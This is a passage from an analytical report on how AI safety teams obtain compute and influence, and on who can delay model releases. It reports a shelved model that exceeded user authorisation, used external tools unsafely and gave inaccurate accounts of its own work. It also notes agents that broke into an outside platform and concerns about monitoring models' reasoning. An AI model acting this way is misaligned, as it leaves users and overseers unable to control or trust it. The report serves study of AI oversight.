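The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts three safety teams that OpenAI has dismantled: Superalignment, then AGI Readiness, then Preparedness in 2026. The AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for AI about as capable as a person in every area. Preparedness assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. Its leader, Dylan Scandinaro, came from Anthropic in February 2026 and held the role for about five months. He is staying at OpenAI to study the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. In July 2026 the company also moved its safety work back into research, much as it had done with the Superalignment researchers two years earlier.

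The Next Web's count omits a fourth group, Mission Alignment, perhaps because it is unclear whether this was a safety team. Altman announced it in September 2024 with Joshua Achiam as its leader. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported, in February 2026, that OpenAI had moved its seven members to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed to TechCrunch that the members had new roles. Accounts of the team's work differ. Platformer says it promoted the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own description, in which the team worked to keep its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But Ftrain quotes a different version of the TechCrunch story, in which the team communicated the mission to the public and to employees.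 If the team mainly did communications, we can learn little about safety research from its closure, and almost nothing about compute.

Disbanding a safety team doesn't necessarily reduce safety work. Researchers who sit with the people training a model may find out about problems sooner, and may be able to run experiments as part of a training project without asking for chips of their own. Holmes sees possible merit in the 2024 reorganisation for OpenAI, but grants that critics had good reason to doubt whether it would give safety enough priority. Nearly half the staff who had focused on long-term risks had also left by August 2024, according to an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, cited in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024).

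Reorganisation also makes compute harder to trace. The Superalignment team could compare its compute budget with the pledge, but once its members were spread across the research arm, no single budget showed how much compute OpenAI was using for the problem. Tech Brew reports that when Farrow and Marantz asked to interview researchers working on existential safety (preventing human extinction or a similar catastrophe), a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing". The reply suggests that OpenAI no longer had an obvious group to point to, though it doesn't prove that nobody there does such work.

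### What the pledge lacked

The pledge had no defined total. OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had secured by July 2023, and "secured" could mean only chips already in use or could also include chips that a cloud provider had agreed to deliver later. If OpenAI had promised a fixed number of chip-hours on a named type of chip, the team would have known what to expect, and the company could not have met its target with hardware that other teams no longer wanted.

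The promise also had no schedule. OpenAI already set compute budgets every quarter and could have included a minimum for this research in each one, starting low and rising as work on the automated researcher progressed. A missed minimum would have been visible within three months. Because the promise had only a four-year deadline, the leadership could refuse every request during the team's ten months and still claim that the compute would come later.

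OpenAI also needed to make someone with the power to allocate chips responsible for the pledge. Sutskever and Leike led the research but had to request compute from executives who were also responsible for training new models and releasing products. If a board committee or a named executive had held the 20 percent as a separate reserve, Leike could have appealed to them when Murati told him to drop the subject.

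Finally, OpenAI provided no way to check whether it was keeping its pledge. Anthropic's sample week in 2026 suggests that a company can at least estimate how much compute its safety researchers use, and OpenAI could have given its board or an outside auditor a similar estimate every quarter. The senators had asked for a percentage only if OpenAI did not intend to honour the pledge, so Kwon never had to provide one after answering that it did.

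## What have interviews and fieldwork found about how safety staff gain support?

Interview studies suggest that ethics and safety staff at technology companies gain support mostly by persuasion. They offer to improve a product, find a manager who will argue for them, or keep their requests so small that nobody objects. The fullest evidence comes from three studies published between 2019 and 2023. Most interviewees were ethics staff at large technology companies, who worked on problems such as racial bias in software. None of the three studies followed a frontier developer's safety team at work or measured anyone's compute, so their findings apply to such teams only by analogy. Accounts from people who know AI companies well support the analogy in places. They also suggest that researchers who are hard to replace have bargaining power, which most of the ethics staff lacked.

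### Who the researchers talked to

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people who handled ethics at well-known technology companies or had made it a personal mission. All worked or had worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or sizeable office in California. The researchers also drew on fieldwork, including meetings of ethics staff. They found that companies had created these jobs largely in response to scandals and outside criticism. But the staff had to work within common industry assumptions that talented engineers can solve any problem, that social problems have technical solutions, and that the market rewards the best solutions. Proposals that fitted these assumptions won cooperation more easily, though they tended to turn open questions into checklists. *Ethics Owners*, a separate report by Moss and Metcalf based on interviews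 and observation, adds that technology companies are good at solutions that work at scale, while ethical harms depend on particular circumstances.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. The participants worked closely with product, policy or legal teams. The study left out people who did only research, which would exclude many safety researchers at a frontier developer. Fourteen participants worked alone, and 11 did responsible AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Participants reported that their companies usually acted only under pressure from the press or regulators. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models close to release.

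The most detailed account of daily work is *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023). It draws on 25 interviews, four of them with machine-learning staff who did not specialise in ethics, and about 40 hours spent at public talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. The interviewees found colleagues friendly and willing in principle, but lacked the authority and resources to get their recommendations carried out. Launch deadlines, performance metrics and constant reorganisation made this harder. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of an ethics team at their own company.

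Two later studies concern people mostly outside companies. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues examined the wider AI safety community through its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce each other and that members carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. Their study helps explain where safety researchers get their ideas and contacts, but not how they get requests for chips approved.

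In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, only one of whom worked in industry. They asked why the field so rarely collects evidence from people. Technical researchers valued such evidence less than social scientists did and collaborated less across disciplines. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that about 1 percent of 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 studied people. Both works are about research on AI's effects, not on company politics, but researchers who seldom interview anyone are unlikely to produce many studies of their own workplaces.

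Ethics staff and frontier safety teams both ask colleagues to spend time on work that brings in little or no revenue, and neither usually controls the product. But ethics staff mainly asked for staff time and money for better data, whereas many safety researchers need chips to run large experiments. Frontier developers also have safety frameworks that require certain tests, while most of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described no formal review. A safety team today may therefore start from a stronger position, at least for work named in its company's framework.

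### Helping a product or a launch

An interviewee whom Ali and colleagues call Kate almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. She picked up their jargon and told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product." Several people in Metcalf and colleagues' study made the same case, and one said that ethics never earns a company money but can save it a lot. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees argued that fixing a problem before launch costs much less than fixing it after. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

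Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that they had good experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, when their suggestions could still change its direction. But product teams often came to them only after training a model. By then any serious objection threatened the launch date, and the ethics staff were often told there was no time.

Safety researchers can make a similar offer when their work has capability spillover. A filter that catches jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) protects the public and makes the product more reliable for the businesses that buy it. A researcher with such a project can request chips from the product team as well as from the safety budget.

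Researchers who describe every project as a product improvement may later find it harder to be honest about a project that matters but improves nothing customers would notice. They may also get less credit. Anthropic, for instance, classifies work as capability research if it serves safety and capabilities equally, so a team could gain chips this way without raising the safety share.

The approach fails when safety and the product conflict. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described cases where the right solution was not to use AI for a feature, which is hard to present as an improvement to the feature. The approach also does little to win support for research on systems that don't exist yet. And a company would probably pay for some of the work that improves its products even if it had no safety team, so a team's success with such projects is weak evidence of how the company would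 treat a more expensive request.

### Measures that managers can use

Large technology companies judge teams by numbers such as revenue, monthly users or clicks. A trust-and-safety worker whom Ali and colleagues call Dave had once heard that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics one of the company's main metrics. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said they had no measure of their work's effect. This made it harder to justify a budget, and volunteers struggled to get credit for the work in their performance reviews.

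The standard of proof could be very high. A doctoral student whom Ali and colleagues call James interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team had to find evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than limiting it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. The company's systems weren't set up to collect the necessary data, so the feature stayed as it was by default.

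Safety researchers usually have more numbers to offer than ethics researchers. *Whose Safety?* finds that 93.8 percent of safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 68.5 percent of ethics papers. A dangerous-capability test gives a score, and if the company's safety framework sets a limit for that score, managers know how they must respond. In Ali and colleagues' study, engineers who tried the fairness tools kept asking for such a limit, but the ethics staff often had none to give.

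But much safety research tries to show that something will not happen. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) contrasts this with mainstream AI research, which succeeds by demonstrating what a system can do. The difference affects how much compute a team needs. Suppose each use of a model independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful behaviour. A test of 1,000 uses would miss the behaviour about nine times out of ten, and the team would need roughly 30,000 uses for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A team with little compute may therefore be unable to produce the evidence that would justify giving it more.

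Measuring also takes time that staff could spend on the problem itself, and it can pull research towards whatever is easy to score. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than missing ones. A technical researcher in industry complained to Bo and colleagues about the field's "obsession with a single metric", which people choose arbitrarily and then treat as the definition of good. A safety team that wins support with such a metric may have trouble persuading managers that a model with a good score is still dangerous.

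### A senior patron

A former engineer and ethics worker whom Ali and colleagues call Morgan said that sometimes no vice president would back the team if it meant getting in the way of someone else's launch. Several of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed believed their own seniority was the reason managers listened to their concerns. One volunteer in data science saw ethical problems but struggled to raise them, because more senior people made the decisions and were not open to scrutiny.

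Staff without that rank looked for people who had it. Dave identified the most influential members of a product team and made sure they attended when he presented his results. Others relied on sympathetic middle managers. One of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees saw that in companies beginning to take ethics seriously, responsibility moved up from engineering managers to boards, senior executives and general counsels, who in some countries are personally liable for violations. Legal liability gives executives a reason to support the work even if they aren't personally sympathetic to it, though they may lose interest once the legal risk is covered.

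A safety team that needs chips would probably benefit most from the support of someone who helps allocate them. A sympathetic lawyer can insist on a test before release but may have no say over the research cluster. None of the three studies of technology companies examined decisions about chip allocation.

Keeping a patron takes a lot of diplomacy. Ayesha, a doctoral student in Ali and colleagues' study, described having to stay on good terms with engineers and not contact them too often. Patrons can leave or lose influence, as Ilya Sutskever did at OpenAI, and a reorganisation can break the connection even if they stay. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and couldn't find out what earlier teams had already tried.

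Formal rules make a team less dependent on any one person. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of a project and sent sensitive cases to a committee. Most of them liked this process. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine-learning conference, several groups went further and recommended a veto over AI projects, with nobody able to overrule it.

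### Asking little of other teams

Safety staff can also survive with little support by needing very little of it. Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagines a rushed, careless AI company where ten employees take seriously the risk that its models will pursue goals nobody intended. Employees are fairly free to do what they think needs doing, but these ten have little political capital, so they can only try to make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them.

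Their safety measures therefore have to use little compute. Shlegeris sometimes pictures the ten having 3 percent of the company's compute. The measures must also create almost no work for anyone else, because the company will undo any that make a colleague's job harder. A technique can still be complicated if the team handles the complications itself.

This scenario is hypothetical, but it fits the interviews. A senior research leader told Metcalf and colleagues that people won't follow an ethics process that gets in their way and adds no value, because they don't have to. Some ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study responded to this problem by making their tools as automatic and easy to use as possible.

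Several people who replied to Shlegeris thought his figure of 3 percent of compute was too optimistic, and none argued that it was too low. One started from 1 percent, since ten people would be 1 percent of a research staff of 1,000, then lowered the figure to 0.3 percent because the ten would need less compute than a capability team and their work would be worth less to the company. Another defended a figure above 1 percent because the team could choose projects, such as monitoring how the company's own staff use its models, that the company would find useful for several reasons.

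The evidence on compute supports the critics. Anthropic appears to use about 4 percent of its compute for all its safety work, and OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had about 25 members and was led by a co-founder, reportedly got 1 to 2 percent. Ten people with little influence would be unlikely to get 3 percent. At Anthropic's rate of spending in early 2026, 3 percent would be about $540 million a year and 0.3 percent about $54 million. The commenter who suggested 0.3 percent thought it was enough for useful safety work.

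The same commenter's main objection was that almost every useful safety measure affects other people's work. Production systems are complicated, and the ten would have to bother colleagues just to find out how things worked. The commenter allowed one partial exception, reviewing records of the company's internal AI use after the fact. Another reply warned that a company might keep information within separate teams, so the ten could not inspect risky projects themselves and would have to persuade someone on each project to do it.

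A team that avoids making demands also ends up with weaker safeguards. Reviewing records of an AI agent's actions disrupts nobody's work, but it may reveal harm only after it has happened. Checking the actions in advance can prevent harm, but it can also delay everyone who uses the agent. Anthropic says it runs such checks on its main internal platform, so a company will sometimes accept a safeguard that affects everyone's work. Such a safeguard probably needs backing from the company's leaders, which the ten people in the scenario do not have.

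### The bargaining power of scarce researchers

Researchers who are hard to replace can ask for more. The clearest example is OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge, which Jan Leike saw as a way to keep researchers. Metcalf and colleagues describe engineers at other technology companies who had earlier used their position collectively to insist on a right to refuse projects they objected to.

Suppose, as an invented example, that losing one researcher would cost a company $10 million in delays and recruitment, and that refusing a request makes the researcher 20 percentage points more likely to leave. The expected loss from refusing is $2 million, so the company gains by granting any request that costs less than that. That amount would pay for more than a hundred projects the size of Anthropic's nine-agent experiment, but it is only about an hour of Anthropic's total compute spending. If 25 researchers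 would leave together, and a refusal raised the chance of that by the same 20 points, the limit would be $50 million, or about a day's spending. The example suggests that individual researchers can bargain for experiments much more easily than for a fixed share of a company's compute.

Promising compute also costs a developer less than providing it. By the time researchers find out that the compute isn't coming, they may have spent a year or more on the project and may not want to abandon it.

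Most ethics staff seem to have had much less power of this kind. Ali and colleagues found that people who raised concerns took on serious personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups. Many participants cited the widely reported departure of Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist, from Google as evidence. Dave had started the ethics work at his company, but he left because he expected that if something went wrong, he would have to blow the whistle without protection. Employees who volunteer for this work are in an even weaker position, since the company already gets it from them while paying them for a different job.

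Technical safety researchers have better alternatives because the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe extends across companies, universities and policy organisations. A researcher who is unhappy at one company may have contacts at several others, which makes a threat to leave more believable. But leaving ends the researcher's influence inside the company and shrinks the safety team. In the discussion of *Ten people on the inside*, a commenter who had talked to many people who left AI companies over safety concerns usually advised against leaving a company with very few safety staff. According to this commenter, most of those who left did so because they found the work unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere, and most had not directly criticised their former employers. A company may not connect such departures with its refusal to provide compute.

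Companies can also reduce their dependence on such people. One reply to Shlegeris suggested that a company might stop hiring people who worry about misalignment if it came to see them as troublemakers, and that automation might let a company work with a tiny core staff. If agents take over more safety research, a team will need more chips while its members become easier to replace.

### What these methods miss

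Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached declined to take part, citing non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or privacy concerns. The researchers contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and four of the 25 refused to be recorded. Rakova and colleagues recorded only 11 of their 26 interviews and otherwise relied on notes, which several participants asked to check first. Chip allocations are probably harder to discuss than fairness reviews, because allocations can reveal what a company is training.

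Anonymity protects participants but makes their accounts difficult to check. A reader cannot tell whether two people in a study worked for the same company, or compare a complaint with the company's records. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director who said that ethical problems rarely came up at his well-managed company. They reported that academics had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias, but they could not name the company.

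Outside researchers can interview employees without the company's permission, but they need its consent to sit in on budget meetings or see the queue for a research cluster. Insiders have better access and may find it easier to win people's trust, though they may also have their employer's interests to consider. Rakova and colleagues worked at Accenture, Spotify and the Partnership on AI, and one of Ali's co-authors worked at Google Research. A policy manager at a nonprofit told Bo and colleagues that AI companies have business reasons to make their models look robust and that people trust the companies' research too readily. Companies' accounts of how well they treat their safety staff call for the same caution.

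Former employees are often easier to interview than current ones because they no longer risk their jobs. But many left because they were unhappy, so their accounts probably overrepresent refusals. Most of the public evidence about frontier safety teams comes from former employees or unnamed sources, and researchers who got the chips they asked for have little reason to talk to journalists. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so safety teams' successes can also stay hidden. Rakova and colleagues' study may instead underrepresent people who gave up early, because its participants had been with their organisations for more than five years on average.

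Even candid interviews can't show which approach works best. A team with a senior patron may get more compute because of the patron, or the patron may have chosen that team because its project already looked promising. Telling these explanations apart would require records of many requests, including the date, the amount, who decided and the reason given. METR's review of Anthropic suggests that a company will sometimes give outsiders that kind of access, though it may also redact what they publish.

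## When can a safety team delay or stop a model?

At the largest AI developers, safety staff test models and give advice, and executives decide. OpenAI's rules let its chief executive release a model against the advice of its safety committee, and only the board can reverse that decision. Test results can still stop a release, as they did when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Within about two weeks of shelving the model, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and the head of its safety reporting resigned over the company's culture.

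Published safety frameworks mostly require executives to consult the safety team before they act. This is weaker than a power to stop, which would keep a model unreleased until the team agreed.

### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

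Staff begin with automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to learn how much a determined attacker could get out of it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report. The framework doesn't name the team responsible for this work. In April 2025 a spokesperson said several teams shared it, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI disputes reports that it has since disbanded its Preparedness team, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

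The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The group can ask for slower tests, such as laboratory studies or attacks by outside experts, and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report on how harm could occur, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger protections. It promises to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

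The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision. OpenAI states that its leadership can also decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". The leadership appoints the group's chair and members for one-year terms, so it could decline to reappoint a chair who opposed several launches. It also decides how much money and staff the framework gets.

| Who | Role in a release | Can they stop it alone? |
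|---|---|---|
| Testing staff | Run the tests and supply the evidence | No |
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation | No |
| Chief executive or delegate | Accepts or rejects the recommendation | Yes |
| Board of directors | Can review and reverse the decision | Yes |

A tester who disagrees with the outcome has no formal appeal that suspends the launch. Employees can report suspected breaches of the framework under a separate policy. They can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive material. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, but it can intervene before a launch only if it learns of the dispute in time.

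During 2026 OpenAI added earlier checks that look more like a power to stop a model. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, had to pass a "blocking" alignment evaluation before employees could use it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that the company should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run (training by reward). It admits that full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, are still an aspiration. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to customers.

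A blocking check requires the people who want to proceed to meet set conditions first. When OpenAI tightened its security rules in August, its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said that projects had to wait until they met the new requirements, and that however long that took, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads" (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). Under a rule like this, a safety researcher doesn't have to win an argument with an executive each time, but the company's leaders still write the requirements and can change them.

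The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how much room that leaves. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded testing and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, which suggests that other work continued. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the release began two days later with stronger safeguards. The tests delayed the model and changed the conditions of its release, but OpenAI was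 defining the standard for Critical models while trying to release one.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 version, staff tested a model and wrote a capability report. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decided together whether the model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. They informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees could report breaches of the policy anonymously.

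If the chief executive needs a named officer's agreement, that officer has something close to a veto. At Anthropic, however, that officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, who was also responsible for improving the models. The testers still only advised. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around safety roadmaps, which it publishes, and Risk Reports, in which it assesses the danger from its models. METR has reviewed one of these assessments and, according to thezvi, questioned its methods but agreed that the risk was low. Such a review gives safety staff outside support, but METR could not have blocked the model.

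Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks. When a model reaches one, staff prepare a case that its safeguards are adequate, and a corporate governance body must accept it before general release. The 2025 documents mention several such bodies, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. A council that must approve a release formally has more power than OpenAI's advisory group. But the documents don't identify who would settle a disagreement between the council and Google's executives, or give the testers a way to appeal. DeepMind has also had no public dispute like OpenAI's to show how the rule works under pressure.

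### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, a new Anthropic policy removed the company's promise to pause if a model became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would continue and set the pace. Dario Amodei defended the change again in the autumn, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei considers the new policy necessary for flexibility. He also argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only while its own models are among the best.

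Suppose Anthropic needed three months to build adequate safeguards. If it led its nearest rival by six months, it could pause and still be three months ahead. If it led by one month, pausing would put it two months behind, and under the new policy it could continue. Every developer can reason this way, so if two companies are level, neither pauses, even if each would prefer that both did. Companies are also most tempted to cut testing short when the race is close.

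The change also weakens the safety team's position inside the company. Under the old pledge, a finding that the safeguards were inadequate was enough to trigger a pause, at least on paper. Now the company also has to consider how far ahead of its rivals it is. Safety researchers know much less about a rival's unreleased model than about their own, so executives are likely to decide that question.

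Calvin objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. He added that Anthropic's second, weaker framework, written for legal compliance, has no binding rules for models used inside the company. That gap matters because Anthropic relies on its own agents for research and engineering.

Amodei answered with examples of restraint that had set Anthropic back. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, then its most capable, in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. He thinks the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold a model back without a pledge. It doesn't fully answer Calvin, though, because a voluntary delay gives staff no commitment to cite when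 the leadership chooses differently. In defence of the change, the old pledge was also weaker than it looked, since the company could remove it whenever it became inconvenient.

Since 2025, OpenAI has similarly kept the option to lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change publicly, and it must stay more protective than the competitor. Its safety staff can at least contest whether these conditions are met.

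### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. The model was meant to do longer and harder tasks with less human help. On 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, the company confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). The Wall Street Journal reported the decision first, and most of the public detail comes from its interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

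The tests found two main problems. The model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised, carrying on without asking permission and in some cases using external tools when that was unsafe. It also described its own work less accurately than its predecessor did, and failed to disclose what it had or had not done (Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). The two problems are worse together, since a user who gets a false report may not discover the unauthorised action.

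GPT-6.1 Astra was also less prone to "laziness", an improvement customers would notice. It gave up less often when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. An agent has to get past some obstacles to be useful, but if it never stops, it may find a way around one that somebody put there on purpose.

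Even a small deterioration can matter at OpenAI's scale. As an invented example, suppose users give a model ten million tasks a day. If a new version exceeds its authority in 2 of every 10,000 tasks instead of 1, the number of such cases rises from 1,000 to 2,000 a day. A test of 1,000 tasks would be too small to detect the difference.

OpenAI has not published the rates. Jain told the Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the report did not identify them (The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). It is also not public how far the model fell short of the company's standard, or whether OpenAI set that standard before seeing the results. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*),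 which suggests a narrow miss.

It is also unclear who made the decision. Jain spoke for it, but under OpenAI's procedure the decision was Sam Altman's or a delegate's to make. The company has not disclosed what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether anyone argued for release. Dishonesty and exceeding authority are not among the three dangers the framework tracks, but they could still matter because a Safeguards Report may rest on the claim that the model reliably follows instructions, which these tests would have undermined.

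Several circumstances made it easier for OpenAI to decide against a release. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so the company gave up only an improvement to its best product. Its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and it had paused some training after an incident with a different model on 20 September. Altman had publicly supported a slower pace of development two weeks earlier. In a calmer period, or with no other flagship to sell, OpenAI might have responded to the same test results by releasing the model with warnings.

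A comparison with GPT-6 Astra also makes the standard hard to infer. According to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found that model more likely than two predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI released it anyway. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, according to The Next Web, so customers might not see the same behaviour. Still, doing worse than an earlier model on one safety test evidently doesn't rule out a release.

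OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the problems and keep refining the underlying model. It gave up a release, but may later sell a corrected version under another name. That is a good result for a safety team, provided the correction removes the behaviour and doesn't just teach the model to pass the two evaluations.

### The resignation of David Robinson

For 12 launches, David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its major models. He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. He resigned shortly after the GPT-6.1 Astra decision. His essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, explains why, and thezvi quotes it at length.

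Robinson criticizes how OpenAI works in general. In the published extracts, he doesn't describe a model he tried and failed to stop. He writes that the company is racing from launch to launch and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" (Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). As far as he knows, in three and a half years he never met a colleague with experience in aircraft or nuclear reactor safety. He wants AI companies to hire such people and plan slowly, with several layers of protection, so that one human error can't cause a disaster. He also wants new science before anyone builds much more capable systems, because he thinks nobody yet knows how to make such models behave safely when unobserved.

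OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and its monitoring during training, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision supports that last point. But Robinson could still be right about the culture, because a company can be careless for months and still catch a bad model at the final check. Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, publicly called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct" and wrote that practices that had been adequate a year earlier no longer were.

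Robinson's account carries weight because he knew the formal procedure as well as anyone and concluded that better rules would not be enough. But thezvi argues that even the careful engineering Robinson recommends, while suited to the systems of early 2026, would not contain systems much smarter than people.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety and had helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), a spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

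Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which examined the breach from outside. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his 8 October post, in which he wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He got no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other models can check that text for signs of misbehaviour. The check fails if the reasoning becomes unreadable or no longer matches what the model does.

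Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep such reasoning open to inspection. He thought OpenAI was suggesting that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to the board and the company's safety bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group, the three fired researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). They also warned that the dismissals would discourage others from speaking openly.

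OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They declined to give details because they regard employment matters as private. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and agreed with the three researchers that the whole industry should commit to keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.

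Both sides may be partly right. The researchers could have broken an information rule while doing honest safety work, and managers could have treated the breach more severely because they already saw them as a nuisance. Outsiders can't judge this without the investigation file and records of how OpenAI handled similar breaches by other staff. The dispute shows that a safety researcher's work with outsiders can depend on what the employer considers confidential. If that is unclear, cautious staff will share less than the rules allow.

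One of Korbak's fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far, and the company signed a new agreement with METR the following month.

### Two resignations at Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until February 2026. In his farewell letter, he warned that "the world is in peril" and said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that he gave no specific reason for leaving. He wrote of pressure to set aside what matters most, but the crises he had in mind went beyond AI, and he planned to study poetry (Tech Brew, 2026). The letter came about two weeks before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but nothing in the quoted passages connects the two events.

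Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in early September 2026. NDTV reported that he warned AI could kill all humans, and that he left before his equity vested. Giving up money makes a warning more credible because it is hard to explain as self-interest. But Coxon's warning was about where the technology is heading, so it is weak evidence on whether Anthropic ignores its safety staff when it makes decisions about a particular model. Neither of the people who resigned identified a test result that the company overrode.

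### What letters and resignations achieve

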